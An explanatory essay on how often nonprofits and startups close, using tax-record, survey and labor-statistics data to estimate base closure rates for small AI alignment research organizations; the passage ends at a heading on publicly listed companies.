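# How often nonprofits and startups close, and what that says about AI alignment research organizations

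## Organizational survival and the question about alignment groups

Researchers who study organizational survival measure how long companies, charities, unions and other organizations last, and try to explain why some end sooner than others. Their findings are relevant to any long-term work that depends on organizations that may not last long enough to finish it. This includes AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend and is partly done at small, young nonprofits.

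An alignment organization is a nonprofit whose main work is technical research on AI alignment. One of the oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000 and spent most of its history on the mathematics of idealised agents. The Alignment Research Center, which opened in 2021, has about four people and does theoretical work. Redwood Research, also from 2021, has about ten people and works on AI control, which means safety measures that hold even if a model tries to get around them. FAR.AI opened in 2022 and mostly runs experiments on existing models.

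Apart from the first, these are ordinary ages for the field. About seventy groups were doing technical AI safety work in 2025, if one counts university labs and company teams along with the nonprofits. Roughly three quarters of them dated from 2021 or later, and the median group had about five full-time staff. (The staff numbers are outside estimates, so they are rough.)

Most of the nonprofits depend on grants from a few funders. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and its main backer, Good Ventures, as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money. Even FAR.AI, which secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, named only five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

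Some alignment groups have closed, some have split, and others have changed what they work on. Small young organizations close in every field, so a few memorable cases are little evidence that something is wrong with this one unless they are compared with the number of groups that survived. The question is whether alignment organizations close, split or change course more often than one would expect of small young nonprofits.

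### Closures, hazards and survival

A closure happens when an organization permanently stops its activities. Mergers, conversions into companies and changes of mission do not count as closures, because people carry on with some version of the work. An exit is a broader category that covers any disappearance from a dataset, whether the organization closed, merged, converted, moved away or merely failed to file its paperwork.

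Theorem, which builds tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, started as a research nonprofit and is now a startup, according to Coefficient Giving. Anyone tracking such a group through charity records would see it disappear, even though its staff kept working. Sociologists often define the end of an organization differently. Michael Hannan writes in *Organizations, Demography of* that an organization's life as an independent actor can end by dissolution, acquisition or merger. A death rate from that literature may therefore include events that a funder would not count as deaths.

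The hazard rate is the probability that an organization operating at the start of a year closes during that year. To estimate it, researchers divide the number of closures by the number of organization-years, where one organization-year is one organization observed for one year. For example, observing 25 groups for four years gives about 100 organization-years. If four of the groups close in that time, the estimated hazard rate is about 4% a year.

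The survival rate is the share of a founding cohort still operating after a given number of years. With a constant hazard $h$, the share alive after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t.$$

At a hazard of 2% a year, $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, so about 82% of the cohort remains after ten years. At 5% a year, $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about 60% remains. The difference of three percentage points compounds each year, so the first cohort takes about 34 years to lose half its members, while the second takes between 13 and 14.

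Real hazards change as organizations age, so the survival rate is the product of each year's $(1-h)$. In an invented population, the hazard is 10% in the first year, then 8%, 6% and 4%, and 2% in every later year. About 75% of a cohort reaches its fourth birthday, which is equivalent to a hazard of roughly 7% a year. An observer who looked only at the population's older members would report 2%. Both numbers are correct, but comparing three-year-old research groups with the 2% figure would make them look alarmingly fragile when they were only young.

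Chance also makes samples of this size hard to interpret. If the true hazard is 2%, 100 organization-years would produce two closures on average, but four or more about one time in seven. If the true hazard is 5%, the same sample would produce four or fewer closures about 44% of the time. Four observed closures are therefore reasonably consistent with either rate.

### Where the study of organizational deaths comes from

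The usual starting point is the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*, on how society and the internal life of organizations shape each other. It proposed that, as a general rule, new organizations fail more often than old ones, which Stinchcombe called the liability of newness. He gave four reasons, which come down to the trouble strangers have in learning new jobs together and winning over outsiders. In *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, Ruef (2002) complains that later researchers heavily cited the roughly three pages on this idea but forgot the essay's wider argument about resources, social standing and how the period of founding shapes an organization.

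Stinchcombe also excluded arrangements that people put together on the spur of the moment for a short-run purpose. He counted a political party as an organization but not a candidate's campaign committee. Some alignment efforts are close to that boundary. A research programme that three people set up for one summer and then wind down has arguably not failed, and including it in the count will make the field look more fragile.

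Twelve years later Hannan and his colleague John Freeman turned the subject into a research programme called organizational ecology. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, first published in 1977, they proposed that organizations change slowly and with difficulty, so a population changes mainly through competition and selection, as some organizations die and different ones replace them. The dominant view at the time was that organizations adapt to their surroundings. According to George (2002), in *Why Do Some Companies Thrive While Others Fail?*, Hannan was partly motivated by the question of why so many organizations fail if they are so easy to reshape.

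The method is more useful here. Organizational ecologists try to collect the life history of every organization of a given kind, including the obscure ones, from founding to death. Hannan's *Research* page lists car makers, banks, credit unions, labor unions, life insurers, newspapers, restaurants and semiconductor firms among the populations he and his collaborators studied. The work is laborious because firms that lasted eight months leave few traces. For the car industry, the researchers relied partly on a 1,568-page catalogue for collectors of vintage cars, and a study of small breweries drew on people who collect beer mats.

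That effort guards against drawing conclusions about what keeps organizations alive from survivors alone, since a list of the organizations operating today leaves out the ones that closed. George quotes Hannan and his former student Glenn Carroll making this complaint about management books, which describe how a successful firm transformed itself and invite readers to copy it, without recording the firms that tried the same thing and went under. A directory of active alignment groups also leaves out the closures, while a list of famous closures leaves out the years that other organizations survived.

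Research in organizational ecology is less helpful on how often organizations change course or split. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990), a review of the field, found a large literature on deaths, a smaller one on foundings and very little on how often organizations change. One study it describes, of voluntary social service organizations, is at least close to the present case. Its results suggested that as an organization ages, changes in core features, such as the sponsor, become rarer, while changes in peripheral ones, such as the chief executive, become more common. If that pattern holds elsewhere, young alignment groups should change course fairly often, for reasons that aren't specific to alignment. The review doesn't treat splits separately, and it would be hard to say what a normal rate of splitting is.

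Some evidence suggests that changing course raises an organization's risk of closure. Hannan's encyclopedia entry reports that most well-designed studies found a higher risk of closure shortly after an organization changed its core structure. George reports that in a Stanford project on nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups, firms that changed their basic model for managing employees were more than twice as likely to fail as similar firms that kept theirs. But firms in trouble have more reason to reorganize, so some of the extra failures may be due to the trouble they were already in.

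### Which organizations to compare with

A base rate is the closure rate in a comparison group, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting expectation for a particular organization. Every organization belongs to many groups with different closure rates, so the expectation depends on which group is chosen. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Redwood Research, for example, is a charity, a young charity, a research institute, an employer of machine learning engineers and a small organization in California, and nothing about Redwood itself determines which of these groups to use.

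The choice of reference class can reverse the conclusion even when everyone agrees on which organizations closed. If alignment organizations close at 4% a year, they close twice as often as a reference class with a 2% annual hazard, but slightly less often than one with a 5% hazard.

Several kinds of organization could be used to estimate how often alignment research groups close. Charities as a whole are the largest group, and governments keep registers of them, but they range from century-old hospitals to sports clubs, and the older ones pull the closure rate towards that of established institutions. New charities are closer in age to alignment groups. Many of them, though, do local work with volunteers and have no payroll, so they can lie nearly dormant for years when a research group with salaries to pay would have to shut. Research nonprofits do the most similar work, but there are far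 fewer of them, and some have an endowment or a university behind them, which a typical alignment group lacks.

Startups exist to make money, but they resemble alignment organizations in other ways that plausibly affect survival. They are young, they compete for the same engineers, and many depend on each new round of funding. But a startup eventually needs customers, and its investors may prefer a quick sale or shutdown to staying small for years. A foundation has no comparable reason to end a group that is doing decent work on a small budget. The startup closure rate is probably a pessimistic comparison for alignment organizations.

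Even within one class, the measured failure rate depends on when counting begins. Carroll, Hannan and their collaborators counted 3,845 attempts to organize a car manufacturer in the United States. Only 11% reached production, so a history that begins with the first finished car leaves out the other 89%. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, make the same point about modern businesses. They note that nearly all earlier research used public registers of established firms and so missed the months of struggle that had concerned Stinchcombe most. They instead used a panel study that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were only beginning to set up a business. The study recorded the month of each step from the first plan to the first revenue. Yang and Aldrich found a much higher early risk of failure than previous studies had.

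This problem is especially serious for alignment groups. Some begin as a few researchers with a grant and no legal entity. Others spend their first years under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that provides a project's legal entity and handles its money and administration. If a study counts alignment groups from their first grant but comparison organizations from registration, the alignment groups will look worse for that reason alone.

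A reference class could be narrowed to match alignment groups closely, for example to nonprofits under five years old, with fewer than ten staff, that do technical research on grants from two donors. But it would then contain so few organizations that its closure rate would depend mostly on luck. Anyone who picks the class after seeing the closures can also get whatever conclusion they want, so researchers should choose it before looking at the closure data.

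Close matching can also hide a cause of closure that both groups share. If alignment organizations close often because they depend on a few donors, they would show no excess closures compared with other nonprofits that depend on equally few. That result would be right if the question were whether alignment work itself is unusually hard on organizations. But it would mislead a funder who wanted to know how many of today's groups will still exist in ten years. That funder needs the unadjusted closure rate, which includes closures caused by dependence on a few donors.

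## How often nonprofits close, and how closures are counted

Most estimates of the share of American nonprofits that disappear in a year fall between 1% and 4%. The lower estimates come from studies of the whole nonprofit population, which includes many organizations that are decades old. The higher ones mostly come from studies that follow newly recognized nonprofits through their first ten or twenty years. Nearly all of these estimates are exit rates rather than closure rates, because researchers have had to infer closures from tax filings.

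### How a closure reaches the tax records

Most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must send a return or notice to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. Churches and some church-related groups don't have to. Larger organizations file Form 990, which includes detailed accounts, and smaller ones can file the shorter Form 990-EZ. An organization with gross receipts of $50,000 or less can instead send Form 990-N, the "e-Postcard", which doesn't include accounts.

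An organization that files no return for three years in a row loses its tax exemption automatically. According to the IRS's *Automatic revocation of exemption*, the loss takes effect on the due date of the third missing return. The law allows no appeal, so an organization that is still active has to reapply for its exemption.

IRS guidance also tells organizations that are shutting down to report it on a final return, and larger filers must add a schedule about what happened to their assets. But a closed charity may have nobody left to fill in the form, and the IRS has little reason to pursue it.

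Many closures therefore appear in the data only as missing returns. Suppose a charity files its return for 2020, closes in January 2021 and never contacts the IRS again. Its first missing return, for 2021, is due in May 2022, and its third, for 2023, is due in May 2024. The charity loses its exemption only when it misses the third, more than three years after it closed. *How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019) corrects for this delay by dating each dissolution two years before the year of revocation.

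A delay this long matters a good deal for organizations as young as most alignment groups, though it would hardly matter in a field of century-old hospitals. If an alignment group filed a tax return for 2023 and quietly closed in early 2024, it would keep its tax exemption until May 2027.

### The purge of June 2011

The Pension Protection Act of 2006 introduced the three-year rule for automatic revocation, along with the e-Postcard. Before then, the IRS had no legal power to revoke an organization's exemption for failing to file, and organizations with revenue of $25,000 or less didn't have to file. A small charity could close in 1995 and remain on the government's list for years.

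In June 2011 the IRS (2011) announced the first revocations, in which about 275,000 organizations lost their exemption at once. It said it believed the vast majority were defunct. An analysis in Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) found that 154,214 organizations on the agency's master list in December 2004 would already have qualified for revocation if the law had existed then. They stayed on the list until June 2011.

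This makes closure rates from before 2011 too low and the rate for 2011 itself far too high. The 154,214 old names alone were nearly seven times the total of about 23,000 organizations that dropped off the list in 1996, a more ordinary year. A study of 2004 to 2010 would count those old names as survivors, while one ending in 2012 would place many years of closures in a single month.

The purge also removed organizations that still existed. The Nonprofit Quarterly analyst knew of one operating seven miles from his desk, unaware that it had lost its exemption, and suspected there were thousands of small volunteer groups like it. Some revoked organizations later regain their status, but their names stay on the revocation list, which the IRS keeps as a historical record. Counting the names on that list therefore overstates the number of closures.

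Devlin and Tian (2026), in *Government funding and the location of charities*, followed Canadian charities from 1990 to 2021 and found that 21% had gaps in their filing years, meaning that they stopped filing and later resumed. Canada keeps a separate file of official closure dates, so researchers can check whether a charity with a gap had closed. Only 0.43% of the charities with gaps resumed filing after an official closure date, so almost all of the gaps were missed paperwork at charities that had not officially closed. An analyst who treated the first missing return as a closure would have prematurely counted about a fifth of the country's charities as closed.

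The delay and the purge also distort the recorded ages of closed organizations. In the Nonprofit Quarterly analysis, the most common age at closure was nine years. Some of those organizations must have stopped work at six or younger, since revocation follows three years of missed filings. The analysis also had to measure age from the year the IRS ruled on an organization's status. The American Diabetes Association dates from 1940 but received a new ruling in 1992, so it appears in the data as 22 years old in 2014.

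### Exits that are not closures

Hernandez Ortiz and Hager (2023), in *Challenges in Assessing the Scope and Dynamics of the Nonprofit Sector*, investigated individual charities that had disappeared from the tax records and found that some had merged. Merged and closed charities tick the same box on their final return, so researchers can distinguish them only by the attachments. One health center in Louisiana did not attach a merger certificate. The researchers inferred the merger from a remark that the center's administrator and accounting manager would keep the same jobs afterward.

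Other charities had restarted under a new tax number. A ballet organization in California marked its 2009 tax return as its last, but a similar organization with a new name soon appeared at the same address, with three of the five board members still in place. Several parent-teacher associations dissolved to stop paying dues to a national body, and independent groups immediately replaced them at the same schools.

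An international professional society in Michigan moved its operations abroad. A theater in Oregon stopped filing and lost its exemption in 2019, but by then it was operating under city control. A nursing home in Pennsylvania sold its assets, apparently to a business. A community group in Texas continued informally after losing its exemption, and a hospital foundation in Ohio stopped appearing separately because its parent charity included it in combined accounts.

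None of these counts as a closure, because people kept doing the work.

Large nonprofits are especially likely to be wrongly counted as closed. In the Nonprofit Quarterly analysis, only the very smallest and the largest size groups had more recorded deaths than births, but few of the large ones recorded as dead had actually closed. Oxford University Press, Inc., for example, with net assets of about $93 million, had become a limited liability company that belonged to the university for tax purposes.

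The tax data can also miss closures. An organization with no staff and no projects can stay on the list by sending the e-Postcard each year. If a research group laid off everyone but kept its legal shell, it would still appear active. Projects under a fiscal sponsor don't file their own returns, so they can end without the tax data showing it. Many groups never register with the federal government at all. Hernandez Ortiz and Hager cite work in Indiana which found that nearly a third of the nonprofits registered with the state were missing from federal records.

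Hernandez Ortiz (2022), in *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations*, objects to treating every closed nonprofit as a failure, because some close after finishing what they set out to do. These nonprofits belong in a closure rate, since their activities have stopped for good, but not in a failure rate. Tax records rarely give a reason for closing, so a national estimate can't separate these nonprofits from those that failed.

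### Checking the tax records against other evidence

The best evidence on how much these errors matter comes from a sample that Hernandez Ortiz and Hager traced for about twenty years. It contained 2,993 public charities, the legal category that covers most organizations people think of as charities. All had filed a full return in 2000. In 2003 a survey firm tried to phone all of them and confirmed that 73 had closed. More than 230 others could not be reached, and some of those had disconnected phones.

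That left about 310 charities that appeared to have closed, or roughly a tenth of the sample after three years. But 191 of them filed a tax return in 2006, 2007 or 2008. Most of the unreachable charities were still operating, and probably no more than 4% of the sample had closed.

The researchers then compared the sample with the government's lists through 2020. By that year, 733 charities had dropped off the master list, which is 24.5% of the sample, or about 1.4% a year. The digitized data showed only 38 of the 733 as having formally reported their termination. Some others had ticked the termination box on paper, but the digitized data omitted it.

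The number of exits counted also depends heavily on which forms a researcher uses. Over a third of the sample, 1,016 charities, had not filed a full or short return continuously through 2017. Of these, 264 had sent e-Postcards at some point, and only 29 of the 264 had used one to report a termination. A researcher who saw only the full and short returns could have mistaken the other 235 for exits, though many had probably only shrunk.

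The corrections so far all lower the closure rate, but a second check gives a higher one. Of the 2,993 charities, 1,354 had answered the 2003 survey and were relevant to its subject. Researchers searched for these online and by phone in 2019 and found that only 773 were still operating under the same tax number. That is a loss of 43% in sixteen years, or about 3.4% a year, more than double the rate from the master list.

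Some of the missing charities may have merged or taken new tax numbers, and others were probably still operating but hard to find. Some charities still on the list may have been dormant. Hernandez Ortiz and Hager don't determine how much each of these contributed. For established charities, it seems safest to treat 1.4% to 3.4% as a rough range for the exit rate, and to expect fewer true closures than exits.

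It is hard to tell how much lower. The researchers examined 21 randomly chosen charities that had left the list, along with others they picked by hand, but they warn that these cases may not be representative.

News reports are a faster source. *Early warning system* (Clerkin and Nguyen, 2026) describes an experiment begun in March 2026 by Candid, a nonprofit that collects data about other nonprofits. A machine-learning model scores about 100 news articles a day on how likely each is to describe a closure or layoffs at a nonprofit. A language model then extracts the details from the highest-scoring articles. In three months the system flagged 65 events in the United States, 58 of them closures. The most common cause given in the articles was cuts in non-federal funding.

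Clerkin and Nguyen call the flagged articles signals rather than confirmed events, and expect the method to miss small charities that close quietly. It appears to miss nearly all closures. Fifty-eight closures in three months is about 230 a year. In 2019, around 533,000 American nonprofits had to report details of their activities to the IRS. If only 1% of those closed each year, there would be more than 5,000 closures, and the method would be finding fewer than one in twenty. One example is the closure of an Ohio charity that had delivered meals to older people for over 70 years, which is the sort of event local newspapers cover. A research group with five employees could easily close without any coverage.

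### Estimates for the whole nonprofit population

The standard American study, *Entry and Exit in the Nonprofit Sector* (Harrison and Laincz, 2008), used the tax returns of public charities from 1989 to 2003. Lu and colleagues report its average exit rate as 2.14% a year for 1989 to 2000. The study also followed new charities. According to a 2014 Nonprofit Quarterly article on young nonprofits, it found that 12% disappeared from the data within five years and 17% within ten.

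These cohort figures imply that risk falls with age. Losing 12% of charities in five years is equivalent to losing about 2.5% a year. Another five percentage points were lost by the tenth year, so charities that lasted five years then left at only about 1.2% a year. Oddly, the ten-year average of 1.8% a year is lower than the 2.14% for charities of all ages, even though that group includes older charities, which should be safer. The two figures presumably come from different parts of the data, and neither is reliable to the second decimal place.

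The Nonprofit Quarterly article doubts that the true losses were this small, arguing that the 2011 purge exposed many closures that earlier statistics had missed. This is a good objection to any rate taken from the government's master list. It is weaker against Harrison and Laincz's rates, which are based on tax returns, because many of the purged organizations had been too small to file returns and so would never have been in the data. The purge does show that Harrison and Laincz's rates provide little evidence about very small charities.

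In *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth*, Harrison and Oxley (2025) used what they believe is the longest panel of American nonprofits and found that 1% to 2% exit each year while new organizations add 4% to 5%, so the population grew every year despite changes in the economy and in regulation. They mainly argue that the number of nonprofits keeps rising because so few leave, and that people who worry about the growth pay too much attention to new foundings. They include e-Postcard filers and allow for missed filings, and they show that omitting either step biases the exit rate. Their exit rate is the best estimate available for nonprofits in general.

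Local studies that count closures more directly give similar rates. Lu and colleagues cite one that used sources besides tax records to identify closures. It found that about 14% of human service nonprofits in Los Angeles County disbanded between 2002 and 2011, or about 1.7% a year. Another study found that 7.6% of "social economy" organizations in the Montreal region, which include cooperatives as well as nonprofits, dissolved between 2007 and 2012, or about 1.6% a year.

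Some national studies report even lower closure rates. Henson (2014), in *The Survival of Nonprofits in the United States*, counted 1,857 failures among 110,758 organizations in data for 1998 to 2003, or roughly 0.3% a year. Lu and colleagues found about 0.7 dissolutions per 100 organization-years, counting only organizations that lost their tax exemption and never regained it. Because many closures go unreported, figures this low probably reflect narrow definitions of closure or strict rules about which organizations to include.

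### The claim that 90% of nonprofits fail

The best-known failure rate for nonprofits, nine out of ten, is far higher than any of these. Ben Carson gave that figure in a television interview in October 2015, while running for the Republican presidential nomination. He was arguing that the scholarship fund he and his wife founded in 1994 showed his skill as a negotiator.

*Ben Carson on Nonprofit Failures* (FactCheck.org, 2015) investigated the claim. Carson's campaign didn't provide a source. Thomas Pollak, program director of the National Center for Charitable Statistics, which maintains research files built from IRS data, told FactCheck.org that the center's data did not support the claim. Of the nonprofits that received tax-exempt status in 2005, 64% still counted as active in 2015. Of those from 1994, the same year as Carson's fund, 51.3% were still active, as were 55% of the public charities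 among them.

Carson gave no time period, which makes the claim almost impossible to test, because nearly every organization ends eventually. A cohort would need an exit rate of about 21% a year to lose 90% of its members in ten years. The same loss would take around 52 years at the 2005 cohort's rate of about 4.4% a year, and 114 years at 2%.

People also say that 30% of nonprofits fail, often adding "within ten years". That figure is plausible, though its origin is unclear. A 30% loss over ten years is about 3.5% a year, and it lies between the ten-year losses of 17% in Harrison and Laincz's data and 36% in the 2005 cohort.

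### Why the estimates differ

The table gives the main estimates as annual rates. For a cohort, the annual rate is the constant closure rate that would leave the reported share of survivors. If 64% remain after ten years, the rate is $1 - 0.64^{1/10} \approx 4.4\%$.

| Source | Organizations and period | Reported result | Exits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and Oxley | US nonprofits, long panel | 1–2% a year | 1–2% |
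| Hernandez Ortiz and Hager | Charities filing in 2000, master list to 2020 | 24.5% gone | 1.4% |
| Harrison and Laincz | Public charities, 1989–2000 | 2.14% a year | 2.1% |
| Harrison and Laincz | New charities, first five years | 12% gone | 2.5% |
| Harrison and Laincz | New charities, first ten years | 17% gone | 1.8% |
| *Ben Carson on Nonprofit Failures* | Public charities recognized in 1994, to 2015 | 55% active | 2.8% |
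| *Ben Carson on Nonprofit Failures* | All nonprofits recognized in 1994, to 2015 | 51.3% active | 3.1% |
| *Ben Carson on Nonprofit Failures* | All nonprofits recognized in 2005, to 2015 | 64% active | 4.4% |

Age explains part of the spread, since the median organization on the master list in 2014 was twenty years old, while a cohort starts with new ones. The 1994 cohort also lost members at a lower average annual rate over 21 years than the 2005 cohort did over ten, which is consistent with organizations closing less often as they age.

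New charities in Harrison and Laincz's data lost 17% of their number in ten years, while the 2005 cohort lost 36%. Age can't explain the difference. The 2005 cohort also includes nonprofits that aren't charities, such as social clubs, but this seems to explain little of it, since leaving them out of the 1994 cohort lowers the annual loss rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

Organization size is a more plausible explanation. Harrison and Laincz studied charities that filed returns, which the smallest charities didn't have to do during the period studied. The 2005 cohort includes every organization the IRS recognized, down to groups with a few hundred dollars. In the Nonprofit Quarterly analysis, 89% of recorded closures were of organizations with assets under $25,000 or too little revenue to have to report any. Timing also matters, because the 2011 purge fell in the middle of the 2005 cohort's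 decade and removed active organizations that hadn't filed along with defunct ones. The recession that began in 2007 may have added some real closures.

"Active" is also a weak test of survival. Fewer than a quarter of the public charities recognized in 2005 filed a return with financial information in 2015. Most of the others still counted as active would have had to file only an e-Postcard, or no return if they were churches. A charity that once had ten employees but now had only a treasurer and a bank account would still count as active.

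The 4.4% rate is a misleading estimate of the risk for a research group with a payroll. Including the disappearance of many tiny groups unlike any research institute makes the risk look too high, while counting groups as survivors after they have stopped doing anything substantial makes it look too low. The data don't show which error is larger.

### Why charities exit less often than firms

Harrison and Laincz found that new charities survive much more often than new firms in services or manufacturing. To explain this, they adapted the economist Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 model of business entry and exit.

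In Jovanovic's model, the founder of a business doesn't know at first how efficient it is. Each year's results are a noisy clue, and the founder revises the estimate. Call the expected value of carrying on $V$, and the value of closing and using the money and time elsewhere $W$. The founder closes the business when

$$V < W.$$

Founders learn most in the early years, because they have little experience to weigh against each new result. Many weak businesses therefore close young. Founders of stronger businesses discover that their businesses are efficient and expand them, so most large businesses have already had good results. The model predicts that exits become rarer with both age and size.

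Harrison and Laincz changed two things to make the model fit charities. First, the people in charge of a charity care about something besides profit, usually the work itself. Second, the law forbids them to pay the charity's surplus or its remaining assets to themselves. In a simplified form, a charity closes when

$$V + M < W_c,$$

where $M$ is the value its leaders place on the work and $W_c$ is what they would gain by closing. $W_c$ is smaller than $W$ because they can't keep the assets.

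Suppose the owner of a small business expects to earn another $50,000 by keeping it open but could close it and sell its equipment for $80,000. The owner does better by closing. The directors of a charity in the same position would have to give the $80,000 to another charity, and they would lose work they believe in. This gives them good reason to keep going, so the charity's results must get much worse before it closes.

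The data fit the model's main predictions. Older charities are less likely to exit, and so are larger ones, even among charities of the same age. New charities also start out smaller than the average for their field and grow faster, as new firms do. But low exit rates alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because they would also appear if charities closed as often as firms and the tax records missed more of the closures.

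Even if the model is right, a low exit rate needn't mean charities are healthy. A post on Econlib about the study suggested that the nonprofit sector would work better with a higher rate, because that would mean donors were paying attention and moving money to organizations that perform well. On this view, some charities survive because nobody with the power to close them checks whether they should stay open.

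In the model, closure is also a choice, which suits volunteer groups better than a research institute with a payroll. The institute will close when the money runs out, however much its directors value the work. Its staff can also leave for better-paid jobs, even though they can't take the institute's assets with them. AI companies hire people with the same skills as alignment researchers, so the reward for leaving may be large. The reasons that charities generally last so long probably apply less strongly to alignment organizations.

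### Research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups

These estimates cover nonprofits in general, public charities, and local populations such as human service providers in Los Angeles. None is specific to research institutes, think tanks or advocacy groups, so any base rate for alignment groups has to come from organizations that do different work.

The best field-specific figures are for the arts. *Birth and Mortality Rates of Arts and Cultural Organizations (ACOs), 1990-2010* (2013), by the Foundation Center and the National Center for Charitable Statistics, covers arts nonprofits in six metropolitan areas, including Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area. About 60% of those that filed a return with at least $50,000 in revenue in 1990 did so again in 2010. The other 40% had closed, merged or fallen below $50,000, an average loss of about 2.5% of the remaining organizations each year.

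The $50,000 minimum makes this comparison more useful because it excludes most of the dormant and tiny groups that complicate the national figures. It also means that an organization counts as lost if it shrinks to almost nothing, which is roughly how a funder would see it. But many of the arts groups were already well established in 1990, so the rate is probably too low for organizations in their first few years.

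The Nonprofit Quarterly analysis offers some evidence that a nonprofit's field makes only a modest difference to its chance of closing. Most types of organization closed roughly in proportion to their numbers, but human service groups had 28% more closures than expected and religious groups had about half the expected number. The religious figure may be artificially low, because most religious organizations don't have to file annual returns and so can't lose their tax exemption for failing to. Nearly half of the organizations on the list had no field recorded, so the analysis could have missed a difference in a small category such as research institutes.

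A researcher could calculate a proper closure rate for research institutes without much difficulty. The tax files give a field code for many charities, which the arts study used to find its sample. The researcher could take every research institute above a minimum budget, follow each one through the yearly files, and note which ones disappear. Few enough would disappear to check each one by hand, which would remove most of the errors that affect national studies.

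Until someone does this, a reasonable starting assumption for a young, staffed research nonprofit is an exit rate of about 2% to 4% a year. The lower end is slightly below the 2.5% that Harrison and Laincz found for charities in their first five years, and the upper end is slightly below the rate for the 2005 cohort. At these rates, between about two thirds and four fifths of such organizations would remain after ten years. Closures should be less common than exits, because some exits will be mergers, moves and conversions.

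## How often startups close

New businesses close much faster than the 2% to 4% a year that seemed a reasonable assumption for young research nonprofits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 79.6% of business establishments that opened in March 2013 were still operating after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten. Over the ten years, an average of 10% of the remaining establishments closed each year.

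### New businesses of every kind

The risk of closing falls steeply as businesses age, which the average does not show. The table gives the share of the 2013 cohort still open at each age and the share of the remaining businesses that disappeared during the year. It also covers professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that includes commercial research labs.

| Age in years | All businesses still open | Lost during the year | Professional and scientific services still open | Lost during the year |
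|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 77.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% | 66.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10.9% | 57.8% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 9.9% | 51.6% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% | 46.3% | 10.3% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 7.7% | 42.0% | 9.3% |
| 7 | 42.8% | 8.4% | 38.0% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 6.8% | 35.7% | 6.1% |
| 9 | 37.6% | 5.8% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% | 30.9% | 7.2% |

Professional and scientific businesses were less likely to last ten years than hotels and restaurants, 38.2% of which did. This may be because many are small consultancies, which close when the founder takes a job elsewhere.

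Other cohorts have similar survival rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) again gives a one-year survival rate of 79.6%, and 18.0% of the businesses lasted 23 years. After the first year, about 6.5% of the remaining businesses in that cohort closed each year. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, reports that 51.6% of businesses founded in March 2019 were still operating in March 2024, slightly more than in the 2013 cohort despite a pandemic in their first year. First-year survival varies more by region and year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a low of 71.4% for businesses opened in the South Atlantic states in 2008 and a high of 84.6% for those opened on the Pacific coast in 2021.

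An establishment is a single place of business, so a new branch of a coffee chain counts as a birth, and its closure counts as a death even if the chain is thriving. The data also leave out businesses that closed before their first March, according to the Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025). A shop that opened in May and closed in January is never counted, so the true closure rate in the first twelve months is higher than 20%.

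Survival is also measured more strictly for businesses than for charities. The bureau tracks establishments through their payrolls, so one that lays off its last employee soon drops out of the count, while a dormant charity can stay on the tax agency's list. This accounts for some of the difference in closure rates, but probably not most of it. Even when arts nonprofits had to keep at least $50,000 in revenue to count as survivors, only about 2.5% dropped out each year, compared with 7.3% of businesses between their fifth and tenth years.

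### What people mean by a failed startup

A startup is usually a company that aims to grow very quickly, whereas most new businesses are shops, building firms, medical practices and the like. Startups often raise money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in many young companies and expect most of their profit to come from a few. People often say that nine out of ten startups fail. They may mean that the company ceased to exist, that its investors lost money, or that it earned less than its founders had projected. The failure rate for the same companies can vary greatly depending on which definition is used.

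In a hypothetical group of 100 startups, investors put $5 million into each one, and every founder projects a tenfold return, or $50 million, within ten years.

| Outcome after ten years | Companies | Average value to investors, per company |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 30 | Nothing |
| Sold cheaply | 25 | $2 million |
| Still operating, but worth little | 15 | $3 million |
| Profitable for investors, but below the projection | 22 | $15 million |
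| Met or beat the projection | 8 | $100 million |

Thirty of the companies closed, 70 lost money for their investors and 92 missed their projections, so the failure rate is 30%, 70% or 92%, depending on how failure is defined. The investors still turned $500 million into about $1.2 billion.

Only the 30% figure is comparable with a nonprofit closure rate. Spread over ten years, it is about 3.5% a year, which would be unremarkable for young charities. Comparing the 92% figure with a charity closure rate would make startups look vastly more fragile, but most of the difference would come from how the two rates are defined.

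Recent data on startup shutdowns cover closures in the first sense but don't give a rate. TechCrunch reported that 966 American startups shut down in 2024, up from 769 in 2023, according to Carta, a company whose software tracks who owns a startup's shares. Carta counted only customers that left because of bankruptcy or dissolution. If 20,000 startups were at risk, the rate would be 4.8%, and with 40,000 it would be 2.4%. The rise of about a quarter could partly reflect the unusually large number of companies that investors funded in 2020 and 2021.

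The same problem affects figures from SimpleClosure, which startups hire to wind them down. In SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns 2025* (2025), companies that had reached Series A, typically the first large round after seed funding, rose from about 6% of shutdowns to about 14%. This suggests that getting past the first funding round doesn't make a company safe, but as SimpleClosure notes, it doesn't show that fewer very young companies are closing.

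For the first half of 2026, SimpleClosure (2026) reported that AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion invested in American startups but made up only 14.4% of the closures it handled. This is weak evidence that AI startups are unusually safe, because it compares a share of dollars with a share of companies. A single company that raised $50 billion would account for 12% of the investment but could add at most one closure. Companies that have just raised money can also operate for a while before it runs out, so any failures among them will mostly come later.

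### Companies on the stock market

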